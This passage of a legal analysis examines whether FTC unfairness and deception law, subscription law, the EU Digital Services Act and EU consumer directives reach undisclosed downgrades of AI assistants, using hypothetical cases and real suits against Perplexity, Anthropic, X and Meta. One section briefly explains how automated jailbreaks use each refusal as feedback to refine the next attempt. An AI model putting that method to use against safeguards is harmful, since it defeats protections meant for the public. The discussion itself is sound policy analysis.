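Two users of Perplexity, an AI search company, sued it in June 2026. They alleged that the company sold fixed-term subscriptions and then cut the service "dramatically" partway through without notice (Konnath, 2026, *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*). The users said Perplexity had sharply reduced Pro subscribers' access to its Deep Research feature. They also accused it of sending queries to less capable models without adequate disclosure, according to the Daily Journal's *Perplexity sued over alleged cuts to premium AI subscription benefits* (2026).

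If the rerouting happened, it was an undisclosed fallback that contradicted marketing about a premium service. Perplexity had already given an innocent explanation for the tighter limits. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), it told a publication in May that some users' accounts were tied to promotional codes and that it had changed its enforcement because of fraud and unauthorized resale. This could explain why some people got fewer searches, but not why a paying subscriber's query would go to a weaker model.

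The plaintiffs may have a stronger complaint than Kahn did about a mid-term cut in service. A monthly subscriber who dislikes new limits loses at most the rest of the month, but someone on a longer plan has paid for months of a service that the company has since reduced.

Isabelo Pascual's complaint against Anthropic is the closest US court case to Case C. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026), Pascual alleges that the company kept charging full price in the spring of 2026 while Claude Code reasoned poorly, lost context and repeated tasks. He also alleges that from March 26 users reached their session limits faster during weekday peak hours.

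Unusually, Pascual does not need to prove from the outside that Claude Code changed, because Anthropic published an account of what went wrong. But the account also helps Anthropic, which attributed part of the decline to a bug and said it had announced the lower default effort. A subscriber can ask for a refund when a service breaks by accident, but to show deception, Pascual would have to identify a statement that the decline made false, or argue that continuing to charge the full price implied that the service was still up to standard.

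### The FTC's AI cases so far

The FTC has sued several companies over how they advertised AI products, rather than over undisclosed changes to them. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC accused it of never testing whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the product's limits. Evolv sold AI-based security scanners to schools and other venues. The FTC alleged that it had exaggerated how well they could detect weapons and ignore harmless objects, and the settlement in late 2024 allowed some schools to cancel their contracts.

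Workado sold a tool meant to detect AI-written text and claimed it was 98% accurate. Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text, little better than chance. The FTC said that the company had trained the tool mostly on academic writing and then marketed it for other kinds of writing. The FTC's 2025 order required Workado to have evidence for its accuracy claims and to email eligible customers about the case, but did not require a payment.

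In all three cases the FTC said the product had never been as good as advertised. In Cases A and C the assistant was right 90% of the time at first, and the operator or developer then made it worse. The accuracy claim was true when the subscriber signed up and became misleading later, so the FTC would need evidence of when the change happened as well as how large it was. Workado is still useful to the agency because it brought that case by comparing advertised accuracy with measured accuracy.

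## Unfairness: harm without a false statement

In its advertising cases, the FTC could compare what a company said with what it sold. If an operator or developer never advertised an accuracy figure or implied that quality would hold steady, the agency has little to call deceptive. But Section 5 also bans unfair practices, and a practice can be unfair even if nobody made a misleading statement. To show unfairness, the FTC has to prove harm and weigh it against benefits, neither of which it has to do in a deception case.

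### The test in Section 5(n)

Congress wrote the test for unfairness into the FTC Act in 1994. The FTC may call a practice unfair only if the practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The agency may treat established public policy as evidence, but not as its main reason.

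That last limit exists because, by its own account, the FTC misused its unfairness power in the 1970s to attack what it saw as violations of public policy. Congress objected, and the FTC set out the present test in a 1980 policy statement. There it also promised not to act on unethical conduct alone, so it could not condemn a hidden change to an AI model just because the secrecy seemed unethical. It ruled out trivial and speculative harms, and said that emotional harm would not ordinarily be enough. A subscriber who missed GPT-4o's warmth would therefore have a weaker claim under the unfairness test than under the deception rules.

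How the test applies to algorithms is largely unsettled. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (*Algorithmic UDAP*, 2025) tried to apply it to a simulated lending model and found little guidance on what counts as substantial injury, when people can avoid it, or how to weigh it against business benefits. The paper concerns lending discrimination, but the same three questions arise when an AI assistant gets worse.

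### Orkin's lifetime guarantees

The closest precedent is the FTC's case against Orkin, a pest control company. Between 1966 and 1975, Orkin sold termite guarantees that lasted for the lifetime of a building as long as the customer paid a yearly renewal fee, at an amount stated in the contract. In August 1980, Orkin began telling about 207,000 of these customers that the fee would rise by 40% or to $25, whichever was greater. The FTC charged it with unfairness and did not allege deception.

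In *Orkin Exterminating Company, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1988), Orkin argued that a mere breach of contract, without deception or fraud, was outside Section 5. The Eleventh Circuit rejected the argument and upheld the FTC's order. By August 1984 Orkin had raised the fees of about 143,000 customers and collected $7,515,674 from the increase, or roughly $53 per customer over four years. The court agreed with the FTC that small individual losses can add up to a substantial injury. It quoted Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1929 that the FTC may need to step in because each person's loss is too small to justify a private suit.

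Orkin had not improved its service in return for the higher fees, so the FTC found no benefit to weigh against the injury. Orkin's lawyers had approved the increase, but this did not help the company because its state of mind was irrelevant. The FTC's *In the Matter of Orkin Exterminating Company, Inc* (1986) required Orkin to restore the fees to their original level and notify each affected customer.

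Orkin charged more for the same service, while the operator in Case A delivers less for the same price. A subscriber would have little reason to care which happened, except that Orkin's customers got a notice and could see the new fee.

The comparison is weakest on the contract. The FTC wrote that the outcome depended largely on what customers could properly have expected, and Orkin's contracts fixed the fee for life. A subscription to an AI assistant usually doesn't guarantee a level of accuracy, and its terms may allow the operator to change the service. In *Kahn*, the judge rejected the claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening usage limits partway through billing periods, though he was applying California law. The FTC would need other evidence of what subscribers expected, so a company still benefits somewhat from saying nothing about quality.

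In a more recent case, the Eleventh Circuit (2026) made the FTC's task easier by holding that Section 5(n) does not also require the agency to show a violation of some well-established policy in the Constitution, a statute or the common law, as Corpay had argued. Corpay sells fuel cards to businesses and enrolled customers in fees without clearly telling them, including three that did not appear in its terms. The FTC estimated the damage at $213 million in late fees and about $320 million in other unauthorized fees, according to Courthouse News. Under this ruling, the FTC would not need to find a separate law against weakening AI answers.

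Corpay also pointed out that customers had kept buying fuel at the same rate after it added the fees. The court replied that this did not show Corpay had disclosed the fees. An AI company that cited steady usage after a hidden cut in accuracy would probably get the same answer. Unlike an unauthorized fee, however, lost accuracy has no exact amount.

### What eight points of accuracy are worth

A subscriber in Cases A and C pays $30 for 20 answers, or $1.50 each. When accuracy falls from 90% to 82%, the average subscriber gets 1.6 fewer correct answers a month, which makes the subscription worth $2.40 less. (The earlier estimate of $2.70 divided the price among the correct answers only.) Across 100,000 subscribers, the loss is $240,000 a month, or $2.88 million a year. Prices have more than tripled since the early 1980s, so Orkin's customers each lost somewhat more in today's money, but the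 amounts are comparable.

The total depends heavily on who loses and on whether anyone can put a price on the loss.

| Assumption | Subscribers who lose | Loss each per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's accuracy falls by eight points | 100,000 | $2.40 | $240,000 |
| A fifth of subscribers lose eight points and the rest lose nothing | 20,000 | $2.40 | $48,000 |
| A fifth of subscribers get all 160,000 extra wrong answers | 20,000 | $12 | $240,000 |
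| The operator sells a version with 82% accuracy for $20 | 100,000 | $10 | $1 million |
| Subscribers would pay $30 for either version | None | $0 | $0 |

The third row is the most realistic for Case A, since shortening prompts would mainly hurt people who upload long contracts. The accuracy they get would drop from 90% to 50%. The total is the same as in the first row, but a loss of $12 out of $30 is much harder to dismiss as trivial.

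The last row is the company's best argument. If similar assistants with 82% accuracy also sell for $30, the FTC can't easily show that anyone overpaid. It could look at how much the operator saved, much as the Eleventh Circuit relied on Orkin's extra revenue. But Orkin gained exactly what its customers lost, whereas an operator might save $50,000 while causing $240,000 of damage, or the reverse. The FTC did count one unpriced harm against Orkin, the customers' lost certainty that their fee would never change. But it also counted $7.5 million in measurable losses, so the precedent does not establish that an unpriced harm is enough by itself.

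The subscription price also doesn't reflect the harm people suffer when they act on a wrong answer. If one in every 1,000 of the extra wrong answers cost someone $500, perhaps because a lease renewed against the tenant's wishes, 160 people a month would lose a total of $80,000. Under the 1980 statement, the agency can count a significant risk of concrete harm, but it would probably need real examples.

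Cases A and C cause the same injury, and under unfairness the FTC does not have to find a claim the developer made to subscribers. That removes its main difficulty with Case C under the deception rules. The FTC must still weigh the injury against the benefits. A lower price or a faster reply is a benefit to consumers, but money the company keeps as profit is not. When Anthropic reduced the default effort in Claude Code, waits became much shorter. A developer short of chips might likewise argue that cutting computation kept the service running for everyone.

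The result may depend on how the FTC defines the practice. If the practice is the cut itself, all of those benefits count, but if it is making the cut without telling anyone, most of them don't, because replies would have been just as fast with a notice. The second definition fits the complaint better. Still, the 1980 statement requires the agency to consider the costs of a remedy, including the higher prices that can result from presenting complex technical data. A line telling subscribers that the assistant now reads only part of a long document would cost almost nothing, but a notice for every adjustment to a model would annoy users and teach them to ignore notices.

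### Weighing a hidden safety filter

In Case B the developer weakens 600 answers a month. Even if all 600 were worthless, the loss would be only $900 at $1.50 each, which looks small beside $240,000. The FTC would have to rely on larger individual losses, such as those of a freelance engineer who signs a bad liability clause after the filter flags the contract by mistake. But if the filter prevents even one serious attack, that benefit could far outweigh the harm from every contract it spoils.

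That comparison is too generous to the developer, because it could have refused openly. What matters is how much safety the secrecy adds.

Secrecy may add some protection, because a hidden filter gives attackers no feedback. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay that criticizes Anthropic's original policy, explains that many automated jailbreaks (methods of getting past a model's safeguards) send a request over and over and use each refusal to improve the next attempt. The essay cites one such attack on Anthropic's classifiers, published by Britain's AI Security Institute. But Anthropic did not rely on secrecy for its filters on hacking and biology.

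Visible safeguards can also make probing expensive. Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that it charges for some refusals related to biology, distillation and frontier AI development to disrupt coordinated attacks. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case the conversation pauses and they can edit the message or choose a weaker model. Innocent users sometimes pay for a refusal, which is unfair in the ordinary sense, but they know they have been refused.

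Anthropic's remaining argument is that a hidden filter catches fewer innocent people. Suppose the filter in Case B flags 540 dangerous requests and 60 innocent ones, and a visible filter has to flag 6,000 requests to catch the same 540. The visible filter affects 5,460 innocent requests, 91 times as many. The hidden filter does less total harm unless a secretly weakened answer is more than 91 times as bad as an open refusal. It probably isn't for a casual question, but it easily could be for a contract that someone is about to sign, since a refusal wastes a few minutes and a bad answer could cost thousands of dollars.

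These numbers are invented, and a developer defending a hidden filter would need real ones. Section 5(n) also favors the visible filter more than a simple total would, because a person who sees a refusal can ask elsewhere and avoid most of the injury. Without evidence that a visible filter had failed, the developer would struggle to show that it needed secrecy. The developer might still win, because the FTC may be unable to prove that 600 weakened answers caused substantial injury.

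### Whether subscribers could have avoided the loss

Subscribers can cancel the contract-review assistant at the end of any month. Some of Orkin's competitors offered to take over the old contracts, but the FTC found no evidence that they would keep the fee fixed for the life of the building. An AI company could therefore argue that its customers are much freer to leave than Orkin's were.

The right to cancel is of little use to people who don't know they need it. In the passage that the Eleventh Circuit quoted, the FTC explained that people can avoid an injury if they see it coming and have a way to escape it, or can limit the damage afterward if they know how. In *International Harvester*, it had added that people must also understand why they need to act. Subscribers in Cases A and C would hardly notice the extra mistakes, so they would not know they had a reason to cancel.

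Orkin also reversed the increase for some customers who complained, but it did not tell other customers that it would do this. The FTC did not accept this as a reasonable way to avoid the loss. ChatGPT's practice of naming the active model only when a user asked has the same flaw.

The FTC recognized in 1980 that consumers could avoid almost any injury by hiring experts to test everything, but that this is often too expensive to be practical. The same problem arises when companies reply that they tell everyone to check important answers. Checking every answer would catch the extra mistakes, but a subscriber who has to pay a lawyer to reread each lease has no use for a $30 assistant.

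### Competition and public benchmarks

A broader objection is that the market will punish companies that weaken their products. The 1980 statement starts from the expectation that markets correct themselves, and AI assistants have strong rivals, many independent testers and customers who can switch easily. If the developer in Case C cuts computation for everyone, testers should find an eight-point drop when they run the model again, and customers can leave.

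This objection is most persuasive in Case C, but even there it depends on frequent retesting and on testers getting the same configuration as customers. It has little force in Cases A and B, because published scores would not reveal an operator's shortened prompts or a filter that affects so few requests.

Even publicly known safeguards make models hard to benchmark. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out that a score measured with the classifiers on can become outdated whenever Anthropic adjusts them, and a score measured with them off describes a model the public can't use.

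Competition can also reward concealment. If buyers can't tell 90% accuracy from 82%, a company that cuts quality saves money and keeps its customers, while an honest rival pays for accuracy it cannot easily prove. The FTC described this kind of failure when it said that sellers who withhold critical performance data prevent buyers from making informed comparisons.

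## Dark-pattern rules and the Digital Services Act

Deception and unfairness law applies to any conduct that misleads or injures consumers. Dark-pattern rules are narrower because they concern screen design, meaning the buttons, menus, defaults and wording that lead a person toward one choice instead of another. In September 2022, FTC staff published a report that defined dark patterns as design practices that trick or manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise have made, and that may cause harm, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *FTC Releases Report on Dark Patterns* (2022).

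Secretly shortening prompts doesn't fit this definition well. Subscribers upload a lease, ask a question and read the answer, and no button steers them. Nothing on the screen shows them that part of the lease was cut. Unlike people caught in a subscription trap, they never face a decision that the design could distort.

An undisclosed alteration affects subscribers' choices about whether to keep paying each month and whether to rely on each answer, but any hidden defect in a product affects choices in this way. If that were enough to make something a dark pattern, a car with a concealed fault would be one, and the term would mean no more than "deception".

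### Menus, defaults and hidden settings

Some alterations do work through the interface, most clearly when a model menu doesn't deliver the model the user selects. With ChatGPT's safety routing, for example, OpenAI let subscribers pick GPT-4o from a menu and then overrode their choice.

A default setting can have the same effect. Suppose the contract-review assistant lets subscribers choose between a strong model and a cheap one. The operator then adds a setting called "smart speed" that sends long contracts to the cheap model, and turns it on for everyone. Subscribers can turn it off, but they can't tell from its name what it does. Claude's automatic switching is different because it comes with a notice. A default isn't a dark pattern just because most people don't change it.

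An operator could also offer an honestly labelled switch but put it where few people will look, such as the fourth page of the account settings. If 60% of subscribers said in a survey that they wanted the assistant to read the whole lease, but only 1% had found the switch, the gap would be good evidence that the design, rather than their preferences, had determined the setting.

The operator in the four test cases offers no such control, so none is a dark pattern of this kind. Case C, in which the developer cuts computation for everyone, would come close if subscribers paid extra to select the developer's best model from a menu.

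### Epic Games, Amazon Prime and subscription law

The FTC's largest dark-pattern cases concern money that people did not mean to spend. In December 2022 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million in refunds. The FTC said that the game's confusing buttons let players buy items with a single press, sometimes while they were trying to preview an item or wake the game from sleep mode. Epic also locked the accounts of customers who disputed the charges. The agency charged both practices as unfair under Section 5, without needing a special law on dark patterns.

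The FTC also had a more specific statute to use against Amazon, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. It covers online offers in which customers keep paying until they cancel. The seller must clearly disclose all material terms before taking payment details, get the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to cancel. The FTC accused Amazon of tricking people into joining Prime, its delivery and video subscription, and then making it hard to leave.

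On September 17, 2025, a federal judge found that Amazon had violated the section on such offers, according to JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B* (2025). Amazon settled eight days later. Fortune (2025) put the civil penalty at $1 billion and the refunds at $1.5 billion for about 35 million customers, an average of about $43 each. According to the law firm Keller and Heckman, the FTC counts this as only its third civil penalty under the statute.

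The subscription to the contract-review assistant also renews every month, so the same statute applies to it. This makes it easier for the FTC to obtain money from the company, because the agency can seek refunds in court without first obtaining a cease-and-desist order and can seek penalties for a first violation if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was illegal.

It is unclear, though, what counts as a material term. On a narrow reading, the phrase means the price, the renewal date and the way to cancel. The FTC relied on a wider reading against MoviePass in 2021. MoviePass sold a plan for one cinema ticket a day, then obstructed heavy users, partly by invalidating their passwords and blaming suspected fraud. The agency alleged that the company should have disclosed these obstacles before charging customers. MoviePass's operators settled, so no court ruled on the wider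 reading.

On the wider reading, an operator that is already shortening prompts when a customer signs up would have to disclose this before taking the card number. This would not help people who joined before the shortening began, because the seller owes the disclosure at sign-up. It would also work poorly in Case C, where the operator collects the payments but doesn't know about the developer's cut.

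California's privacy statute defines a dark pattern as a user interface that substantially impairs people's autonomy or choices, whatever the company intended. But a change on a server doesn't alter the interface, and the definition mainly cancels consent obtained through a dark pattern. A subscriber could use it against a misleading switch that lets the operator sell the text of uploaded leases, but not against a weak answer.

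### Whether dark-pattern law adds anything

Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that legislators should leave dark patterns to existing law. Milder tactics, such as a preselected box for marketing emails, are annoying, but customers can take their business elsewhere. Fake countdown timers and confusing double negatives are deceptive, and it has never mattered whether a seller deceives people with words or with a button. Dickinson adds that rules written for one technology raise compliance costs and often leave nearly identical conduct unregulated.

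The last objection is serious for AI services. If a statute punished companies for inaccurate model menus, a company could comply by removing the menu and letting a router secretly select the model. Its users would then know less than before.

The FTC staff's categories also support Dickinson. One of the staff's four types of dark pattern is a design that creates false beliefs, and their examples include comparison-shopping sites that claim to be neutral but rank products based on payments. Such sites closely resemble the sponsored advice in Case D, and the FTC could sue over either as ordinary deception.

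The case for separate rules is stronger on remedies. Section 5 alone would not have let the FTC collect a billion-dollar penalty from Amazon for a first violation. Separate rules can also cover designs that aren't deceptive, such as a cancellation process so long that people give up. Unfairness law may cover some of these too, but it requires more proof. An undisclosed alteration, however, involves no design for a dark-pattern rule to regulate, so deception law must cover it.

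### Which services the Digital Services Act covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) explicitly bans dark patterns, but it applies only to intermediaries, companies that handle information supplied by others. Some intermediaries only transmit the information or keep temporary copies, while hosts store it at a user's request. An online platform is a host that also spreads users' content to the public, such as a social network or a marketplace. A search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites.

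An AI assistant is hard to classify under the Digital Services Act because it writes its own answers. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, law professor Joan Barata says that a service like ChatGPT does not seem to transmit, cache or host in the Act's sense.

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). That is more than Bing's 119 million but less than half of Google Search's 364 million. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts partly by searching the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing the risks its service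 poses to society and submitting to independent audits. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its global annual revenue.

The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform instead of a search engine. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) points out that platforms benefit from safe harbor, the principle that a company isn't liable for what its users upload. Calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers are someone else's material, which OpenAI might have welcomed.

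The designation leaves it unclear whether the Act covers much of what people do with ChatGPT. In Stan's example, a request for the names of the candidates in a local election should fall under the Act, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, compare the decision with Snapchat's designation, which covers its social network but not its messaging. They see a case that the chat function is a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. It is also uncertain whether the Act would apply if ChatGPT read an uploaded lease without searching the web.

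Where a chatbot appears also matters. A Commission source cited in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is built into X.

The contract-review assistant may be a host, because it stores the leases that subscribers upload, much as an online storage service does. It is neither a search engine nor a platform. The articles most relevant to hidden changes therefore apply unevenly.

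| Article | Who must comply | Main duty | ChatGPT | Contract-review assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | All intermediaries | Explain in the terms any restrictions on what users provide | Yes, at least for search | If it is a host |
| 17 | Hosts, including platforms | Give reasons for restricting a user's content or service | If it is also a host | If it is a host |
| 25 | Online platforms | Avoid deceptive or manipulative interfaces | If it is also a platform | No |
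| 27 | Online platforms that recommend content | Explain the main ranking criteria and let users change any options | If it is also a platform | No |
| 34 | Very large platforms and search engines | Assess risks to society | Yes, from January 2027 | No |

### A choice that Meta kept undoing

Article 25 prohibits platforms from designing, organizing or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make "free and informed decisions". An explanatory passage in the Act, quoted in DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025), describes dark patterns as practices that impair choices "either on purpose or in effect". A platform therefore cannot defend a misleading design by showing that it did not intend to mislead.

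Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, relied on this article and others in a 2025 lawsuit against Meta. Facebook and Instagram let users choose a feed not based on profiling, meaning predictions from their personal data. But the personalized feed returned whenever they moved to another section or reopened the app.

In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make Dutch users' choice of a feed without profiling permanent. According to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* (2026), the court did not accept that people who move around an app have deliberately decided to undo an earlier choice. It reasoned that having to choose again each time led to "choice fatigue" and infringed their autonomy. The court found that Meta had breached Article 27 and Article 38, which requires the largest services to offer an option without profiling. It also described the repeated resetting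 as contrary to Article 25.

Meta appealed, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. The court rejected Bits of Freedom's complaint about a small downward arrow beside the words "For You" in Instagram's iPhone app, because it thought most users would recognize the arrow as a menu. By this standard, a plainly visible menu of models or effort levels should be acceptable even if most people never open it.

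The ruling remains provisional. Meta stopped contesting the breach in the appeal but said it would contest it in full proceedings. By May 2026 it had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

The Meta case is a close precedent for an AI company overriding a user's choice from a model menu. A ChatGPT subscriber who selected GPT-4o did not decide to change models by mentioning a painful breakup, just as an Instagram user did not decide to change feeds by opening the video section. The case is also good evidence against Dickinson's view, because the court did not need to find that Meta had made a false statement.

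The precedent has limits. Article 27 concerns systems that rank or recommend content, which differs from choosing which model will write an answer. The Commission has not designated ChatGPT as a platform. OpenAI also had a safety reason for its switch, and a court might accept a temporary override for someone in distress if the app announced it.

The Commission has also applied Article 25 to a misleading label. Part of its €120 million fine against X in December 2025 concerned the blue checkmark, which users could take as proof that X had verified an account, although anyone could buy one. A menu that names one AI model when another produces the response is misleading in much the same way.

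### Mekić v. X and the right to an explanation

Articles 14 and 17 come closer than the dark-pattern rules to giving users a right to be told, and neither depends on interface design. Article 17 requires a host to give specific reasons when it restricts a user's content, or suspends all or part of the service, because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms.

Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic, paid X $9.68 a month for a premium account. In October 2023 he posted about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for images of child abuse. X's automated system associated the post with child exploitation, and X restricted his account. It stopped suggesting the account in searches, removed his posts from search results and hid them from the timelines of people who didn't follow him. He learned of this from other users. X at first answered his emails with only a stock reply.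 Its lawyers confirmed the restriction in January 2024, after X had lifted it.

Mekić represented himself in a European procedure for claims of up to €5,000. X argued that its main features had worked throughout. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court (2024) held that X had still broken its contract, because a subscriber is entitled to the other features too. X also relied on terms that let it withdraw paid features "with or without notice". The court found those terms unfair under EU consumer law and disregarded them.

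The court also found that X had violated Article 17, because reduced visibility was a restriction and none of X's messages explained it properly. X argued that it could not be expected to send explanations on such a scale, but the judge answered that the Act requires more of large platforms.

Mekić received $1.87, the price of his subscription for the days in question. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, calls this the first damages award under the Act, but the court awarded the money for breach of contract. It refused to declare that X had acted unlawfully under Article 17, because Mekić by then knew why X had restricted him and had claimed no harm from X's failure to tell him sooner. That reasoning considerably weakens the right to an explanation, since users who know enough to sue will often have learned most of what the company should have told them.

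Case B, the hidden safety filter, is very similar, because an automated system mistakes innocent material for something dangerous and a paying customer gets worse service without notice. The freelance engineer with the chip-design contract could argue that a deliberately weakened answer is a partial suspension of the service, but that is a stretch because the assistant did answer. The developer, which owns the filter, also may not be a host, because it doesn't store the contract at the engineer's request. If the developer does count as an intermediary, Article 14 would require its terms to mention such restrictions, though a general sentence might be enough.

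Leerssen also considers the argument that explanations help people evade a filter, which Anthropic later made for hiding its Fable 5 safeguard. He accepts that this can happen, but Article 17 has only narrow exceptions, for misleading commercial content and law enforcement, and the court did not add another. For hosts, at least, EU legislators decided that the person affected should get an explanation even if it makes the filter somewhat easier to evade.

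Data-protection law may be more useful to a person who only suspects a restriction. In a similar case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X in April 2026 to give a user extensive access to data about a temporary automated restriction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data* (2026). Trade secrets did not justify a blanket refusal, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). The right of access does not depend on whether a service is a host or a platform, so the engineer could ask the operator and the developer whether a filter had flagged the account. Leerssen also reports that a Belgian politician, Tom Vandendriessche, used data-protection rules on automated decisions to win about €27,000 from Meta over undisclosed restrictions.

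### The four cases under Article 25

Article 25 does not apply to the contract-review assistant as it stands. It could apply if the operator built the assistant into a professional network where members publish posts, because the product would then count as an online platform.

The operator would first point out that Article 25 does not apply to practices already covered by data-protection law or by the EU directive on unfair commercial practices, which protects consumers and prohibits misleading omissions. Most hidden changes that affect private tenants would therefore fall under consumer law. This exception may be narrower than it sounds, since both the Amsterdam court and the Commission applied Article 25 to services that ordinary consumers use. Freelancers and small firms using the assistant for work are not consumers under the directive, so Article 25 could help them where the directive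 does not.

Case A depends on what the subscriber sees. If the screen shows the complete lease beside the answer while the software has deleted a third of it, the interface gives a false impression that the subscriber relies on when deciding whether to reread the lease. If the screen shows only a text box and a reply, it is much harder to argue that the interface misleads. The operator's best argument would be that the deletion happens outside the interface. But the Act defines an interface as software, not just what appears on the screen, so it could be read to cover the deletion.

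Cases B and C have a different problem, because Article 25 binds the company that runs the platform. The developer makes the change but does not operate the interface, and the operator does not know that the answers it displays have been weakened. Since a dark pattern can exist "in effect", even without intent, a regulator could in theory pursue the operator. That would punish the wrong company, and the operator could do little to fix the problem. If the developer ran its own platform with a model menu, Case C would be stronger, but the name in the menu would still be accurate, and the dispute would again be about what users could expect from it.

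Case D fits the wording of Article 25 best, since the operator presents advice that a sponsor paid for as the assistant's own opinion. It is also the case most likely to fall within the exception, because consumer law already covers disguised advertising. Article 26, which has no similar exception, may matter more. It requires platforms to label each advertisement and name the company behind it. ChatGPT began showing advertisements to some European users in August 2026, and from January OpenAI must keep a public record of them. An undisclosed instruction to favor a sponsor would be an advertisement missing from that record, and a regulator could prove the omission without judging the quality of the advice.

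## EU consumer law: misleading omissions and services that fall short

Ordinary EU consumer law, rather than Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, governs most disputes between a business and a private customer. Much of that law consists of directives, which each member state has to write into its own statutes. Three of them apply to a weakened AI assistant. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive governs how businesses treat consumers, the Digital Content Directive governs the quality of digital services, and the Unfair Contract Terms Directive governs the standard terms that customers accept without negotiating. Under the Digital Content Directive, a subscriber can get money back without showing that anyone was misled.

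### Misleading actions and omissions

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005), applies to anything a business does, says or leaves out in direct connection with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. It applies during a contract as well as before one, so it still covers an operator that starts shortening prompts months into a subscription. It also applies where the business has no contract with the consumer, so a developer that sells its model only through operators could be liable for how it treats their subscribers.

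Article 6 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading actions. A business may not give false information, or present true information deceptively, about matters such as a product's main characteristics, the results to expect from it, or the results of tests on it. The ban applies only if the conduct is also likely to lead the average consumer to a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made, such as buying the product or keeping it. A menu that lists GPT-4o gives false information if another model answers. So does a developer that advertises test scores from a stronger configuration than the one its customers use.

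A business breaches Article 7 if it leaves out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, and the omission is likely to change that decision. The same rule applies if the business hides the information, gives it unclearly or too late, or fails to reveal a commercial purpose that is not obvious from the context. The operator in Case D fails to reveal such a purpose when it rewrites prompts to favor a sponsor. A court also considers how much room the business had to give the information, but an app that can display a whole lease can also display a one-line notice.

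The FTC does not treat a pure omission as deceptive, meaning silence from which the circumstances give consumers no reason to infer anything, but a European court starts with what the consumer needed to know. In Case C, where the developer cuts computation for everyone, the American dispute is over whether a model's name implies a steady level of quality. In Europe, even if the name implied nothing, a subscriber deciding whether to pay another $30 arguably needs to know that the assistant's error rate has risen from 10% to 18%.

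The developer could fairly say that users don't need to be told about changes to server settings that don't affect accuracy, and the directive's preamble refers to only "a limited number of key items of information". But those items include a product's main characteristics, and accuracy is surely one of them for an assistant that people pay to read contracts.

The average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". According to the preamble, judges must decide for themselves how such a person would react, rather than apply a statistical test. Regulators therefore don't need the survey the FTC might need, but the result is less predictable. A judge who believes that well-informed people expect AI services to change all the time could reject a claim for that reason alone.

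Conduct that is neither misleading nor aggressive is still unfair under Article 5 if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's decisions. Professional diligence means the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect, judged by honest market practice and good faith. A developer that defended quietly tuning its models as standard across the industry would have to show that the practice is honest as well as common.

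In 2013, however, the EU's Court of Justice held that a misleading practice is unfair even if the trader was diligent. The case concerned an Austrian travel agency that had advertised certain hotels as exclusive to it on particular dates. The hotels had promised exclusivity and then broken the promise, so the brochure was false although the agency had been careful. The operator in Case C would be in much the same position if the developer's cut made its advertising false.

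The European Parliament and Council's newer *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) addresses the conduct more directly. It makes it always unfair to withhold the fact that a software update will worsen a consumer's use of a digital service, so a court doesn't have to consider what the average consumer would have done. Member states have had to apply the directive since September 27, 2026, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. If moving a hosted model to a cheaper configuration counts as a software update, the developer in Case C is in serious legal trouble. The developer would argue that an update is new software, not a lower setting on its own servers. The rule would be hard to apply to the operator, which didn't know about the change.

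National authorities enforce most of these rules. The Italian and French penalties against Apple over slowed iPhones are the obvious examples for a case about a hidden change to an AI model, since both authorities penalized Apple for what it didn't tell users about an update. Italy's competition authority has also applied the rules to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In June 2025 it opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers might be invented, and it closed the case after the company promised clearer warnings. That case concerned unintended mistakes. An authority investigating a deliberate change would also want the company's records, and the directive's preamble supports requiring a business to produce evidence for its factual claims.

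### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the 2005 directive and apply in every member state without national legislation. It would carry over the rules on misleading actions and omissions and add a chapter on digital practices. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the draft confirms that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. This would help a subscriber on an annual plan, who has no monthly renewal to point to but keeps relying on the assistant.

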